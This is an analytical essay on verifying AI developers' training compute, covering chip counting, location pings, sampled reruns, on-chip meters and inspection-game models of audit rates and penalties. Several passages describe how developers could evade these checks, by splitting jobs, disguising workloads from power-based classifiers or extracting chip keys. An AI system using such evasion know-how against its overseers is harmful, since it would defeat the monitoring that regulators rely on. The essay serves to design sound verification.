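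Counting chips is enough to answer some questions. Meta's cluster had about 24,000 chips, which could supply about 45 million GPU-hours over the 78 days that Llama's training would take at full scale. Even at 60 percent utilization, well above what Meta achieved, that comes to 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP in the 16-bit format, so the cluster could not have reached 10^26 FLOP in that time.

The EU's lower threshold is harder to check with this method, the simplest form of compute accounting. The declared run leaves about 14 million GPU-hours, enough for another 2 × 10^25 FLOP at Llama's utilization. To rule out a second run above 10^25, an auditor would need evidence of what the other chips did for a little over half of those hours.

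The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Inspections are also labor-intensive, and they show a site's state only on the day of the visit unless inspectors leave cameras or other monitors behind.

Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often replace missing technology. For example, counting chips during a site visit can partly substitute for a secure location signal from each chip. Temporary access to a developer's code would let a verifier record the power use of known workloads and recognize similar ones later, which is otherwise difficult when a state is trying to hide its activities. The argument is convincing for known sites, and it gives regulators measures they can use before better tools arrive. Access does not help much with hidden sites,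 because inspectors need to know where a site is before they can visit it.

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* warns that every additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information. That risk is a major obstacle to access between the United States and China. A domestic regulator can accept it more easily because it can bind auditors to secrecy and punish leaks. Chip counts are ready to use except that officials in the EU, New York and Illinois still have no stated legal right to enter a data center.

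### Where the chips are

Location verification tests whether a chip is where its owner says it is. In the leading method, a server in a known place sends the chip a signal and measures how long it takes to receive a reply that proves the chip's identity. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Slow equipment adds to the delay and makes this limit less precise. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area.

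Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS would not work as well as pinging the chip, because GPS signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake. The ping also doesn't reveal the chip's exact address or the data on it. But it depends on a secret key stored in the chip. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting that key the main security problem, since anyone who extracted it could imitate the chip from somewhere else.

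Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s, according to Dorsey (2026) in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. Transformer reports that Nvidia says its chips can already gather the necessary data. An earlier study by IAPS, a Washington think tank, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

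*Tracking AI Chips*, a newer assessment published in September 2026 by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, is more cautious. It compares the possible methods by how accurate and secure they are, how easily regulators can repeat them, and whether regulators can verify the results. It ranks pings above inventory software, inspections by mail or video, and other ways of locating a chip remotely. CSET recommends a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, at what it calls a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It expects the system to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but also finds significant shortcomings that limit the system's net value and that it says have received too little attention.

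CSET and IAPS may disagree less on cost than it seems, because an estimate for software leaves out the cost of inspectors and a permanent operator. They differ more over what they expect a ping to achieve. CSET treats an unexpected result as a lead for an inspector to follow up, which seems safer while it is uncertain whether the chips' keys are secure.

CSET would let each responsible company choose a method at first, then have BIS decide after a trial period whether to require a particular one. It also proposes that a single body know where each chip is meant to be, even after several changes of owner. A third party certified by BIS would run the servers, because chip sellers would have a conflict of interest in checking on their own customers.

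For a compute rule, location checks help find chips that have left their declared sites, but they don't show what a chip is computing. A chip confirmed to be at its declared site could be training a model or serving users.

### Data centers that nobody declared

Satellites can photograph construction sites and cooling equipment, and infrared cameras can detect the heat from a large data center, all without the owner's cooperation. But these images do not show which chips are inside, and Baker and colleagues class satellite images among the less robust methods that could supplement their main layers.

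Larger training runs are much harder to overlook. At Llama's utilization, about 32,000 H100s could complete 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and the chips alone would draw 22 megawatts. A run of 10^25 FLOP in the same time would need about 3,200 chips and 2.2 megawatts. Developers can also make a run easier to overlook by spreading it over several smaller sites.

Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onward and relying less on searching for secret buildings. Fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023, according to Ansari, who considers a registry of individual chips feasible in the near term. Each chip would get an identifier, and its owner would report when it was sold, moved or destroyed. Such a registry works best for new chips, because someone would first have to locate the ones already sold.

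Many chips have been diverted. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips continue to reach China through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia. CSET calls the diversion indisputable but says its exact volume is unknown. Without that figure, nobody can estimate how much undeclared compute exists, let alone the probability of finding it. Of the four claims, the claim that there are no hidden chips has the weakest evidence, so in a real regime the 0.3 would probably apply to it.

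### Rerunning a sample of the work

A verifier can confirm that a developer trained a model as described by repeating part of the training. Shavit proposed the best-known design in 2023, and most later work on verifying training runs builds on it. In Ansari's summary of the design, software on the chips regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights (its parameters) during training. The software computes a hash of each snapshot, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data changes, and stores the hash or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. If the developer later alters a snapshot, it will no longer match its hash.

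Later, inspectors examine the records of a random sample of chips. They can rerun the training from one snapshot with the declared data and code, and check whether the result matches the next snapshot. A match is strong evidence that the declared work took place. They can then calculate the number of operations from the model and the data, without guessing the chips' utilization.

Rerunning only a sample of the training reduces the compute needed for verification. Rerunning 1 percent of Llama's training would take about 308,000 GPU-hours, or 13 days on 1,000 chips. How large the sample should be depends on how much risk of missing a violation the regulator will accept.

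Verification by rerun has two main difficulties. The first is that the verifier needs the weights, data and code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so both sides have to trust the computer that does the rerun. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order" between rival states. It is a smaller problem for a domestic auditor, who could work on the developer's premises. The second is that a developer could design data and code to fool a partial rerun. Baker and colleagues list tests for such data and code among the open research problems. Ansari places the whole approach in the research stage.

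In theory, a zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need for a shared computer. It proves mathematically that a computation followed certain rules, without revealing anything else about it. These proofs are still too slow for large models. *Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training* reports that earlier systems handled only inference (running a finished model) or LoRA (fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a model), and only up to about 13 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has 31 times as many. The paper proposes a new system and argues that a proof must add less than 10 percent overhead to training to be acceptable.

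Another design collects evidence from the cables between servers. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes small devices called network taps that record the traffic and give the verifier only hashes of it. The developer keeps the full records. When the verifier asks for a random selection, the developer enters those records into an isolated computer that checks them, partly by repeating the computation, and releases only an agreed result such as "pass" or "fail". The design aims for equipment that can be installed in existing data centers within weeks or months, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1 percent. Nobody has yet shown that a complete system can meet these goals.

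The draft also discusses false alarms, which affect every technical check. A hash may fail to match because of cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. An agreement would soon collapse if the parties treated every mismatch as a violation, but accepting every excuse would remove the deterrent. The author wants engineers to test the system until they know its typical false alarms, and wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch.

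Few people work on verifying training compute. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya counted about 40 participants at an early workshop on verifying AI treaties. By May 2026, a workshop hosted by the research group FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). In August, Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026) still described those building the technology as a small group of engineers. Individual pieces have working demonstrations, but no one has publicly tested a full system at the scale of a frontier training run.

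### Security features inside the chip

The chip itself could record what it does. Many chips already have "secure boot", which lets them start only with approved system software. If that software also kept a signed log of the chip's work, a verifier could compare the log with the developer's report. Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of the methods they consider.

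A related feature, confidential computing, keeps data encrypted while a program that both sides have approved runs on it. The verifier gets the answer and a digital signature confirming which program produced it. Nvidia's H100 has a version of this, and the UK AI Security Institute has used such technology to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers it usable today for less sensitive work at a limited scale. Large training runs need many GPUs, and Ansari reports that existing versions do not cover work shared among several, although Nvidia has said that a later generation will. Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers to be able to break the current versions.

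A chip could also measure training compute directly by counting its own operations. The H100 already has counters for this, but engineers built them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner. One proposal for a tamper-resistant meter would use thousands of small security circuits that take up less than 1 percent of the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

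Adding a separate secure processor beside each existing chip would be faster. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years. When Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, this approach was still in the research stage.

All these features require trust in whoever designed and made the chip. A domestic regulator might accept Nvidia's word, perhaps after an independent security review. China and the United States would each have little reason to rely on a monitor built into the other's chips.

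### Inference first, training later

Some researchers would verify inference first and training later, because they consider inference easier to repeat. With a fixed model and the same settings, a verifier needs only the input text and a little computing time to check whether the declared model produced a given output. Training changes the model at every step, so verifying a training run requires a series of snapshots, the exact data and much more computing time.

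The two activities also move very different amounts of data. A million tokens of text take up a few megabytes. Chips training a model together have to exchange corrections to its parameters, and a full set for Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to limit what a data center can do. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast connections within the group and slow ones to the outside, enough to send and receive text but too slow for efficient training. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. Advances in training over slow connections will weaken such a limit, and Ansari notes that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet links.

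If a verifier could show that nearly all of a site's chips were serving users, it would also show that too little capacity remained for a large undeclared training run. Verifying inference in this way would be useful well before anyone can verify training directly. One reply in the online discussion of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends verifying inference first and relying on later audits of finished models until tools for verifying training are ready.

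A proposal from October 2026 would use hardware to separate training models from running them. *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, a Nautilus article by two of the proposal's authors, describes chips that can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Manufacturers would make only these chips during a pause of perhaps ten years. Chips customers already own that can train models would still need some other check.

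The main objection is that inference checks are not yet strict enough. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that existing prototypes would let developers continue some training, although stricter versions introduced early could probably delay training by at least a year. One difficulty is that training can involve inference. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model learns from answers produced by inference. A verifier could confirm that the chips were running an approved model without knowing what the developer did with its output.

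Inference checks are also poorly suited to the laws now in force, which depend on how many operations were used to train a model. Inference checks on Meta's other chips could show an official that no second large run had taken place there, but the official would still have to check Llama's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP against Meta's records.

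## How does detection probability determine how much to inspect?

A regulator with weak tools has to audit companies more often to deter the same violation. If the tools are weak enough, even auditing every company every year will not deter it. That threshold depends on how much a company gains by breaking the rule and how much it loses if caught.

In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, first published in 1968) assumed that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. The expected gain depends on the probability of conviction and on the punishment. His analysis covered tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as theft and violence, so it carries over easily to companies. He also included the cost of enforcement, and because police and courts are expensive, the best policy may leave some offenses undeterred.

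### When does a violation pay?

Suppose a company could gain an amount *G* by training a model above a legal threshold without reporting it, perhaps because it skips safety tests or launches earlier. If an audit reports a violation, the company loses an amount *P*, which includes the fine and any other loss, such as canceled contracts. With an audit rate of *a* and a detection probability of *d*, breaking the rule brings the company, on average:

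G − adP

Complying brings no gain, and with a false-alarm rate of *f* its average result is −afP. The company does at least as well by complying if:

a(d − f)P ≥ G

The false-alarm rate matters in this deterrence condition because a penalty deters violations only if violators are more likely to face it than honest companies. If audits flagged both equally often, the penalty would give companies no reason to comply.

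Suppose a company would gain $100 million by breaking the rules, the penalty is $1.5 billion, and there are no false alarms. The EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion for a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion. The gain is one fifteenth of the penalty, so the overall chance of getting caught in a given year has to be at least 1 in 15, or 6.7 percent, to deter it. The table shows how often the regulator would have to audit to reach that level.

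| Detection probability (*d*) | Audit rate needed (*a*) | Audits a year among 40 companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | No rate is enough | – |
| 0.067 | 100% | 40 |
| 0.10 | 67% | 27 |
| 0.25 | 27% | 11 |
| 0.50 | 13% | 6 |
| 0.90 | 7% | 3 |

As tools improve, the amount of inspection worth doing rises and then falls. With very weak tools, audits have little deterrent value, although they may still correct honest mistakes or show engineers where the tools fail. The need for audits is greatest just above the point where deterrence becomes possible. Beyond that point, better tools reduce the number of audits needed, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Raising *d* from 0.10 to 0.25 spares the regulator 16 audits a year, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.90 spares it only three.

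A regulator with a fixed budget can sometimes get past that point by doing fewer, deeper audits. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour about an inspector who divides effort between two parties. The inspector should concentrate on one party, chosen at random, if each extra unit of effort raises the detection probability by more than the one before, and should spread the effort across both if each unit raises it by less.

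For example, suppose a quick audit costs $1 million and catches 5 percent of violations, while a thorough one costs $4 million and catches 60 percent. With $40 million, the regulator could give all 40 companies a quick audit, but a violator would have only a 5 percent chance of being caught, which is too low to deter. It could instead pick 10 companies at random for a thorough audit. Each company would have a 25 percent chance of being audited, so a violator would have a 15 percent chance of being caught, more than twice what deterrence requires. But if the quick audit caught 30 percent of violations, auditing everyone would be better.

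### The price of a false alarm

Suppose auditors object whenever the two standard estimates of training compute differ by more than a set tolerance. With a tight tolerance, they catch 90 percent of understated totals but wrongly object to 30 percent of honest ones. With a looser tolerance, they catch 70 percent and wrongly object to 3 percent. In the running example, the required audit rate is 11 percent with the tight tolerance and 10 percent with the looser one, so the extra detections don't quite make up for the false alarms.

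That calculation assumes that an honest company pays the full penalty after a false alarm. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a false alarm a separate, smaller cost, which is more realistic if the company can clear its name. If clearing its name costs $50 million, the order reverses, and the tight tolerance requires an audit rate of only 7.5 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for the loose one. A quick and fair way to contest findings therefore helps both the companies and the regulator, because the regulator can then use more sensitive tests.

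### Why a $1 million fine cannot deter

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation could not deter the violation in the example at any audit rate. Even if the state audited every company and caught every violation, the violator would pay $1 million and keep $99 million of its $100 million gain. Under the $3 million maximum for repeat violations in New York and Illinois, it would keep $97 million. A state would have to find a hundred separate violations at $1 million each for the fines to match the gain. Any real deterrence has to come from losses other than the fines, such as damage to the company's reputation or a lawsuit by investors.

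Raising the penalty takes far fewer resources than raising the audit rate, because audits require skilled labor while a fine mostly transfers money. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society loses least when the probability of conviction is close to zero and the fine is high enough to make up for it. In the example, a penalty of $15 billion would lower the required audit rate at *d* = 0.5 to 1.3 percent.

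Few regulators could impose a $15 billion penalty. Becker suggests that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. A single false alarm could also ruin an honest company, and many companies could not pay that much.

### When the regulator chooses too

So far the audit rate has been fixed and known to the company. A regulator may instead change the rate during the year, for instance by cutting audits when everyone seems to be complying. Game theorists call this situation an inspection game, and they began studying it in the 1960s to analyze arms control, according to *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995).

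In the simplest version, the regulator decides whether to audit and the company decides whether to comply, and neither can see the other's choice. Let *c* be the cost of an audit and *B* the benefit to the regulator of catching a violation. No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the company always complies, the regulator saves *c* by not auditing. If the regulator never audits, the company does better by violating, and then the regulator wants to audit again.

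The game settles only when both sides act unpredictably, each with a probability that leaves the other with no better option. With no false alarms, the company is indifferent when the expected penalty, adP, equals its gain. If a share *x* of companies violate, the regulator is indifferent when the expected benefit of an audit, xdB, equals its cost. The equilibrium is therefore:

a = G / (dP)

x = c / (dB)

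The detection probability, *d*, is in the denominator of both fractions, so better detection lowers both the inspection rate and the violation rate. Suppose an audit costs $2 million and catching a violation is worth $40 million to the regulator. Raising *d* from 0.25 to 0.5 then lowers the share of companies audited from 27 to 13 percent and the share that violate from 20 to 10 percent.

The formulas no longer apply when tools are very weak. At *d* = 0.06, auditing a known violator is still worth an average of $2.4 million, more than the $2 million it costs, so the regulator would audit every company. Every company would still violate the rule, because the expected penalty of $90 million is less than the gain. Kolokoltsov and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that a company prefers to comply if it is certain to be inspected.

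#### Does the penalty matter at all?

The formula for *x* does not include the size of the penalty, so in the model a larger fine lets the regulator audit less but does not reduce the number of companies that violate the rule. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), a paper on training AI models to oversee one another, calls this the "paradox of penalties" and notes that researchers have disputed whether it holds when the game is repeated or has more players.

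The paradox depends partly on what the regulator gains from an audit. In the version that Kolokoltsov and colleagues solve, the inspector keeps the fine, so a larger fine makes audits more attractive and does reduce violations. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which models audits of whether developers have removed the influence of deleted data from their models, also defines the regulator's surplus as fines minus the cost of auditing. Such a regulator would have a bad incentive, though, because it would lose its income if everyone complied.

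Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, replace perfectly rational players with people who imitate more successful players. In their simulations, high penalties suppress crime very effectively. Penalties only slightly above the gain from the crime also work well, and intermediate ones work worst. When inspectors are extremely rare, the size of the penalty stops mattering. These results are weak evidence about how to set a fine for AI developers, because they come from random fluctuations in populations of imitators, which are a poor match for a few large companies with legal departments.

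#### Announcing the audit rate

A regulator can escape the paradox by committing to an audit rate in advance. At *d* = 0.5, it could announce that it will audit a random 14 percent of companies every year. A violator would then expect to pay $105 million for a gain of $100 million, so a company that believed the announcement would comply. Without the commitment, 10 percent of companies would violate the rule at nearly the same audit rate.

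In what game theorists call inspector leadership, the inspector announces its inspection strategy in advance. Avenhaus shows that this can bring about full compliance even when audits sometimes raise false alarms, provided that the announcement is credible. The regulator should publish how often it audits and keep secret whom it will audit next.

A promised audit rate is hard to keep because, if the policy works, auditors find almost no violations, and a legislature looking for savings may conclude that it can do without the audits. A statute protects the audit rate better than an agency's annual plan does. Illinois, for example, requires large developers to have an audit every year, whatever the previous one found.

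### How many items to check

Within an audit, the detection probability often depends on how many items the auditor examines. The items might be job records, chips or saved snapshots of a training run. If a share *v* of them involves a violation, a randomly chosen item is clean with probability 1 − v. The probability that *n* independently chosen items are all clean is (1 − v)^n, so the probability of finding at least one violation is:

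1 − (1 − v)^n

If 1 percent of items involve a violation, an auditor who inspects 300 items at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation. Using a tool that recognizes only half of the violations it examines has the same effect as halving the violation rate, so the auditor would need to inspect about 600 items for the same chance.

The number of items an auditor must inspect for a given chance of detecting a violation depends on the share of items in violation and hardly at all on the total number. Suppose a company uses about 3,200 H100 chips for an undeclared 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP. If it has 100,000 chips, the run uses 3.2 percent of them, and an auditor with a perfect tool would need to check 93 chips at random for a 95 percent chance of finding one used in the run. If it has a million chips, the run uses only 0.32 percent, and the auditor would need to check 935.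 Large developers can therefore hide a run of a given size more easily than small ones.

Larger samples also produce more false alarms. If the tool wrongly flags 1 percent of clean items, 600 samples from an honest company will produce about six false alarms, and almost certainly at least one. The auditor needs a second, more careful test for flagged items before accusing anyone. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), on the role of cloud providers in regulation, warns that even a 5 percent error rate in identifying customers' workloads may be too high, given the possible consequences of a wrong report to a regulator.

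#### Samples that are not independent

The formula assumes that each sample is an independent draw from all the items, which is often false in practice. Suppose a company has 100 data centers of equal size and uses one of them entirely for an undeclared run, so that one percent of its chips are in violation. An auditor who checks 300 chips drawn at random from the whole company has a 95 percent chance of finding the run. If the auditor saves on travel by choosing three data centers at random and checking 100 chips in each, the chance drops to 3 percent.

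The company may also influence the population the auditor samples from. In an early RAND study, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered that the inspected side might tamper with the population to make a violation harder to find.

Developers could also split a large job into many small ones that each look harmless, a practice known as compute structuring. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, propose a way for cloud providers to detect this and judge it probably practical. Their method relies on assumptions about what providers can observe, and they discuss future changes in AI workloads that could invalidate it. If a provider links the jobs, auditors could treat them as one item rather than checking each separately.

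Repeating an audit raises the chance of catching a fault, but by less if the auditor misses the same faults every time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls (its internal safeguards) each year and recognizes a faulty one 80 percent of the time. The chance of catching a particular fault is 32 percent in one audit and 68.6 percent over three. The three-year figure holds only if the auditor has a fresh chance each year to recognize the fault. If the auditor's tool always recognizes 80 percent of faults and never the rest, the three-year figure falls to 63 percent, and no number of further audits would raise it above 80 percent.

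The paper concludes that improving detection is more useful than adding auditors, because automated checks cost almost nothing to repeat. Mathematically, doubling the number of controls checked has the same effect as doubling the detection probability, so the choice between them depends only on cost. A tool for verifying training compute may be far more expensive than an automated check of a company's data practices.

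### Random and scheduled audits

In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus worked out how often the inspectors should check passengers, given the fare and the fine, and found that the actual rate was about right. According to his model, fines should have covered the costs at that rate. One reason they didn't, he suggests, is that habitual fare dodgers recognized the inspectors before they could check anyone. Similarly, a company that knows when inspectors will arrive can pause a forbidden workload or move it elsewhere.

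A violator can learn from even a surprise inspection once it is over. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) restates and extends Dresher's game, in which an inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods. The violator can count the visits, and the inspector can detect a violation only while it is happening.

Suppose an inspector makes one visit in 12 months, and the penalty for getting caught equals the reward for an undetected violation. Von Stengel's formula then gives a 1 in 13 chance of a visit in the first month. If the inspector hasn't come yet, the chance rises to 1 in 12 in the second month and keeps rising until a visit is certain in the last. But a company that waits until the inspector leaves before breaking the rule never gets caught, and it succeeds 85 percent of the time. In the other 15 percent, the visit comes in the final month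 and leaves no time for a violation.

A regulator can remove this advantage by making a separate random choice every month. With a 1 in 12 chance each time, a company that was inspected in March would be as likely as any other to be inspected in April. The average would still be one visit a year, but about 35 percent of companies would have none in a given year and others would have two or more. The inspectorate would need a flexible budget and would have to explain to some companies why they received more visits than their competitors.

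Von Stengel finds that committing to a random schedule helps the inspector in this game too. A violator who knows the inspector will keep to the schedule acts legally while any inspections remain. The period after the last inspection is still unprotected, which is another reason not to fix the number of inspections in advance.

Surprise matters less when an audit relies on records. An auditor who arrives in December can examine January's job logs if the company had to keep them and could not change them. The yearly audit in Illinois can therefore cover a whole year even if everyone knows the date. A regulator could combine scheduled audits of records with random visits to check the chips, as long as detection comes within the response window, which *Timely inspection and deterrence* calls the "critical time".

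### Auditing past violators more often

Regulators can also use the results of earlier audits. Winston Harrington proposed a model for this in 1988, prompted by the enforcement record of the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency rarely pursued the violations it observed, and the expected penalties were small compared with the cost of compliance, yet companies complied much of the time.

*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes Harrington's model and tests it in a laboratory. In the model, the regulator divides companies into two groups with different inspection rates and fines, and moves them between the groups based on whether inspectors find them in compliance. A company that violates the rules therefore risks years of close inspection as well as the immediate fine.

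The same principle would lower the audit rate in the running example. At *d* = 0.5, auditing 10 percent of companies a year produces an expected penalty of $75 million, less than the gain of $100 million. Suppose a company found in violation also had to spend five years in a strict group, where extra inspections and delays cost it another $500 million. The expected loss would rise to $100 million, matching the gain, so a 10 percent audit rate would be enough instead of 13 percent.

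Harrington's approach cannot work if the fine is far too small. With a maximum penalty of $1 million, a company in the strict group would still gain from breaking the rule even if it were audited every year, so the threat of being moved there would add little deterrence. To make the threat effective, the law would need to give membership in the strict group some other serious consequence, such as a delay in releasing the company's next model.

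The evidence for the model is mixed. In a laboratory experiment by Cason and Gangadharan, participants' compliance changed less sharply than Harrington's theory predicts, and a simple model of imperfect decision-making explained the difference. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that the result may not hold if companies differ and the regulator does not know their compliance costs. *Regulatory dealing revisiting the Harrington paradox* proposes another explanation for the agency's leniency, which is that it tolerated some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere.

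For training compute, the main difficulty is that a company with an undeclared data center may pass every audit and stay in the lenient group. A regulator should reduce its audits only for the types of violation that earlier audits could have found. It can also choose whom to audit based on what companies report, for instance by looking more closely at totals just below a threshold.

### Do companies behave this way?

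Most companies probably don't calculate *a*, *d* and *P* before deciding whether to obey the law. *Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter on the theory of inspections, acknowledges that inspected parties choose to comply in the vast majority of cases. Officials and political scientists have criticized game theorists for assuming that a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus answers that showing compliance is stable requires working out what would happen if a party stopped complying. The calculation is most useful to regulators for testing whether a rule would deter the least scrupulous company it covers.

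The choice between more audits and larger fines also depends on attitudes to risk. Becker cites state-level studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of the punishment. In his theory, this means that the offenders liked risk. If the executives of AI companies are similar, a regulator should favor more frequent audits over larger fines. If they dislike risk, large fines would work better than the deterrence condition suggests. Neither the crime studies nor theory alone can show which is true of these executives.

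Violators also adapt to the test, so a detection probability measured on cooperative companies is too high. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports that classifiers using physical signals such as power recognized ordinary AI training almost every time, but were much less reliable when the operator disguised some forms of training. Adapting the detector to these disguises recovered much of the lost reliability. A regulator should base its audit rate on the detection probability for the best available disguise, and measure that probability again when new disguises appear.

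The gain from breaking a rule is even harder to estimate than the detection probability. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged about $2.7 billion a month. If breaking a rule let a company of that size launch a model early and raised its revenue by 10 percent for two months, it would take in more than $500 million extra, though the added profit would be smaller. With a gain of $500 million and a penalty of $1.5 billion, the regulator would have to audit 67 percent of companies to deter violations at *d* = 0.5, and at *d* = 0.25 even auditing every company would not deter them. A regulator that assumed a gain of $100 million would audit far too little without knowing it.

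Some companies also gain more from violations than others. Avenhaus notes that inspectors should put more effort where violations are more profitable, and that violations will still be concentrated there. A fine based on turnover, like the EU's, roughly scales with company size, while a fixed maximum fine deters less as the industry grows. A smaller penalty for companies that report their own violations would also change how much inspection is needed.

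Finally, a fine deters only if the regulator can collect it. If appeals and settlements cut the average payment by half, the effective penalty in the example is $750 million, and every audit rate in the table doubles. A young company with $200 million in assets cannot pay more than that, even if the legal fine is larger. To deter it from a violation worth $100 million to it at *d* = 0.5, the regulator would have to audit it every year.

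Taking away the gain helps in such cases. The European Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, and in Kolokoltsov and colleagues' version of the inspection game, a violator who gets caught also loses the profit. If the young company stood to lose its $100 million gain on top of its $200 million in assets, the required audit rate would fall from 100 to 67 percent. Withdrawal without a fine would deter much less, because a company that risked only the gain would have no reason to comply unless it was certain to get caught.

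## When verification improves, should companies disclose more or less?

A reliable way to check a company's compute figures makes them more useful to a regulator, which can then reasonably ask for more of them. It can also make some disclosure unnecessary, because it can confirm the one fact a rule depends on while the company keeps the rest private. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the information goes to the public, a regulator or an auditor.

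### A smaller penalty for companies that report themselves

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, extended Becker's model of crime to offenders who can turn themselves in. A company that reports its own violation pays a reduced penalty, *r*, and the regulator does not audit it. A company that stays quiet risks an audit and the full penalty, *P*. With an audit rate of *a* and a detection probability of *d*, staying quiet costs a violator adP on average, so it reports itself if:

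r ≤ adP

The regulator should set *r* equal to adP. If *r* is higher, violators won't report themselves, and if it is lower, the expected penalty for breaking the rule falls.

In the earlier example, with a $1.5 billion penalty, an audit rate of 14 percent and *d* = 0.5, the reduced penalty is $105 million. A company that would gain $100 million from breaking the rule still has no reason to do so. A company that would gain $150 million breaks it with or without the scheme, but under the scheme it reports the violation and pays $105 million for certain instead of taking a 7 percent chance of losing $1.5 billion.

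The regulator saves the audits it would have done on companies that confess. If 4 out of 40 companies confess, the regulator saves about half an audit a year. With weaker tools, at *d* = 0.1, it would have to audit 70 percent of companies to keep the expected penalty the same, and four confessions would save it nearly three audits. Kaplow and Shavell prove that, in general, errors in audits increase the savings from self-reporting, so the savings shrink as tools improve.

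When a company reports its own violation of training compute rules, the early information is probably more valuable than the audits it saves. A regulator that learns of an unreported run in its second week still has time to respond, while a yearly audit might find the run months after it ended. The reduced penalty for self-reporting should therefore have a deadline, because otherwise companies could finish the run before confessing.

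Better tools also let the regulator set a higher penalty for companies that confess. If *d* rises to 0.75 and the audit rate stays at 14 percent, the expected penalty for not confessing rises to $157.5 million. The regulator can then raise *r* to the same amount, which also deters the companies that stood to gain $150 million.

When violations differ in severity, Kaplow and Shavell find that the regulator should audit companies most often if they report nothing, and not at all if they admit to the worst violation. If audits catch everything, and confessing costs $105 million for the worst violation and $50 million for a lesser one, the best audit rates are 7 percent for companies that report nothing, 3.8 percent for those that admit to the lesser violation and zero for those that admit to the worst. The EU's system, by contrast, tends to put less scrutiny on companies that report nothing,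 because the European Commission has little reason to look at the records of a provider that sends no notification.

In the model, if the scheme works perfectly, every violator confesses, so any company that an audit accuses of hiding something is innocent. No real scheme will work that well, but the result is another reason to give companies a quick way to contest a finding.

Self-reporting fails when companies risk little by staying quiet. Under California's maximum fine of $1 million, the same chance of getting caught would justify a reduced penalty of only $70,000, which would make no difference to a company with $100 million to gain. A company with a hidden data center that no audit would find would not confess if it faced even a tiny penalty. If confessing also cost the company $80 million in canceled contracts, the reduced fine in the main example could be no more than $25 million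 for the company to still come forward. If meters monitored every site all the time, a confession would save the regulator few inspections.

### When silence looks like bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will tend to do so even if no law requires it. Economists call this unraveling.

Suppose five developers can cheaply prove what share of their chip-hours their reports account for, and the true shares are 95, 85, 70, 50 and 20 percent. Customers and insurers prefer a high share. If nobody publishes a proof, customers and insurers can only assume the average, 64 percent, so the three developers above that level gain by proving their figures. The two still silent average 35 percent, so the developer at 50 percent gains by publishing too. Only the developer at 20 percent stays silent, and customers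 and insurers can infer from its silence that its share is low.

Without a trustworthy test, any developer could claim 95 percent, so unraveling can't start. Unraveling is therefore the clearest argument that better verification leads to more disclosure. A regulator might only have to approve a test and list the companies that have passed it.

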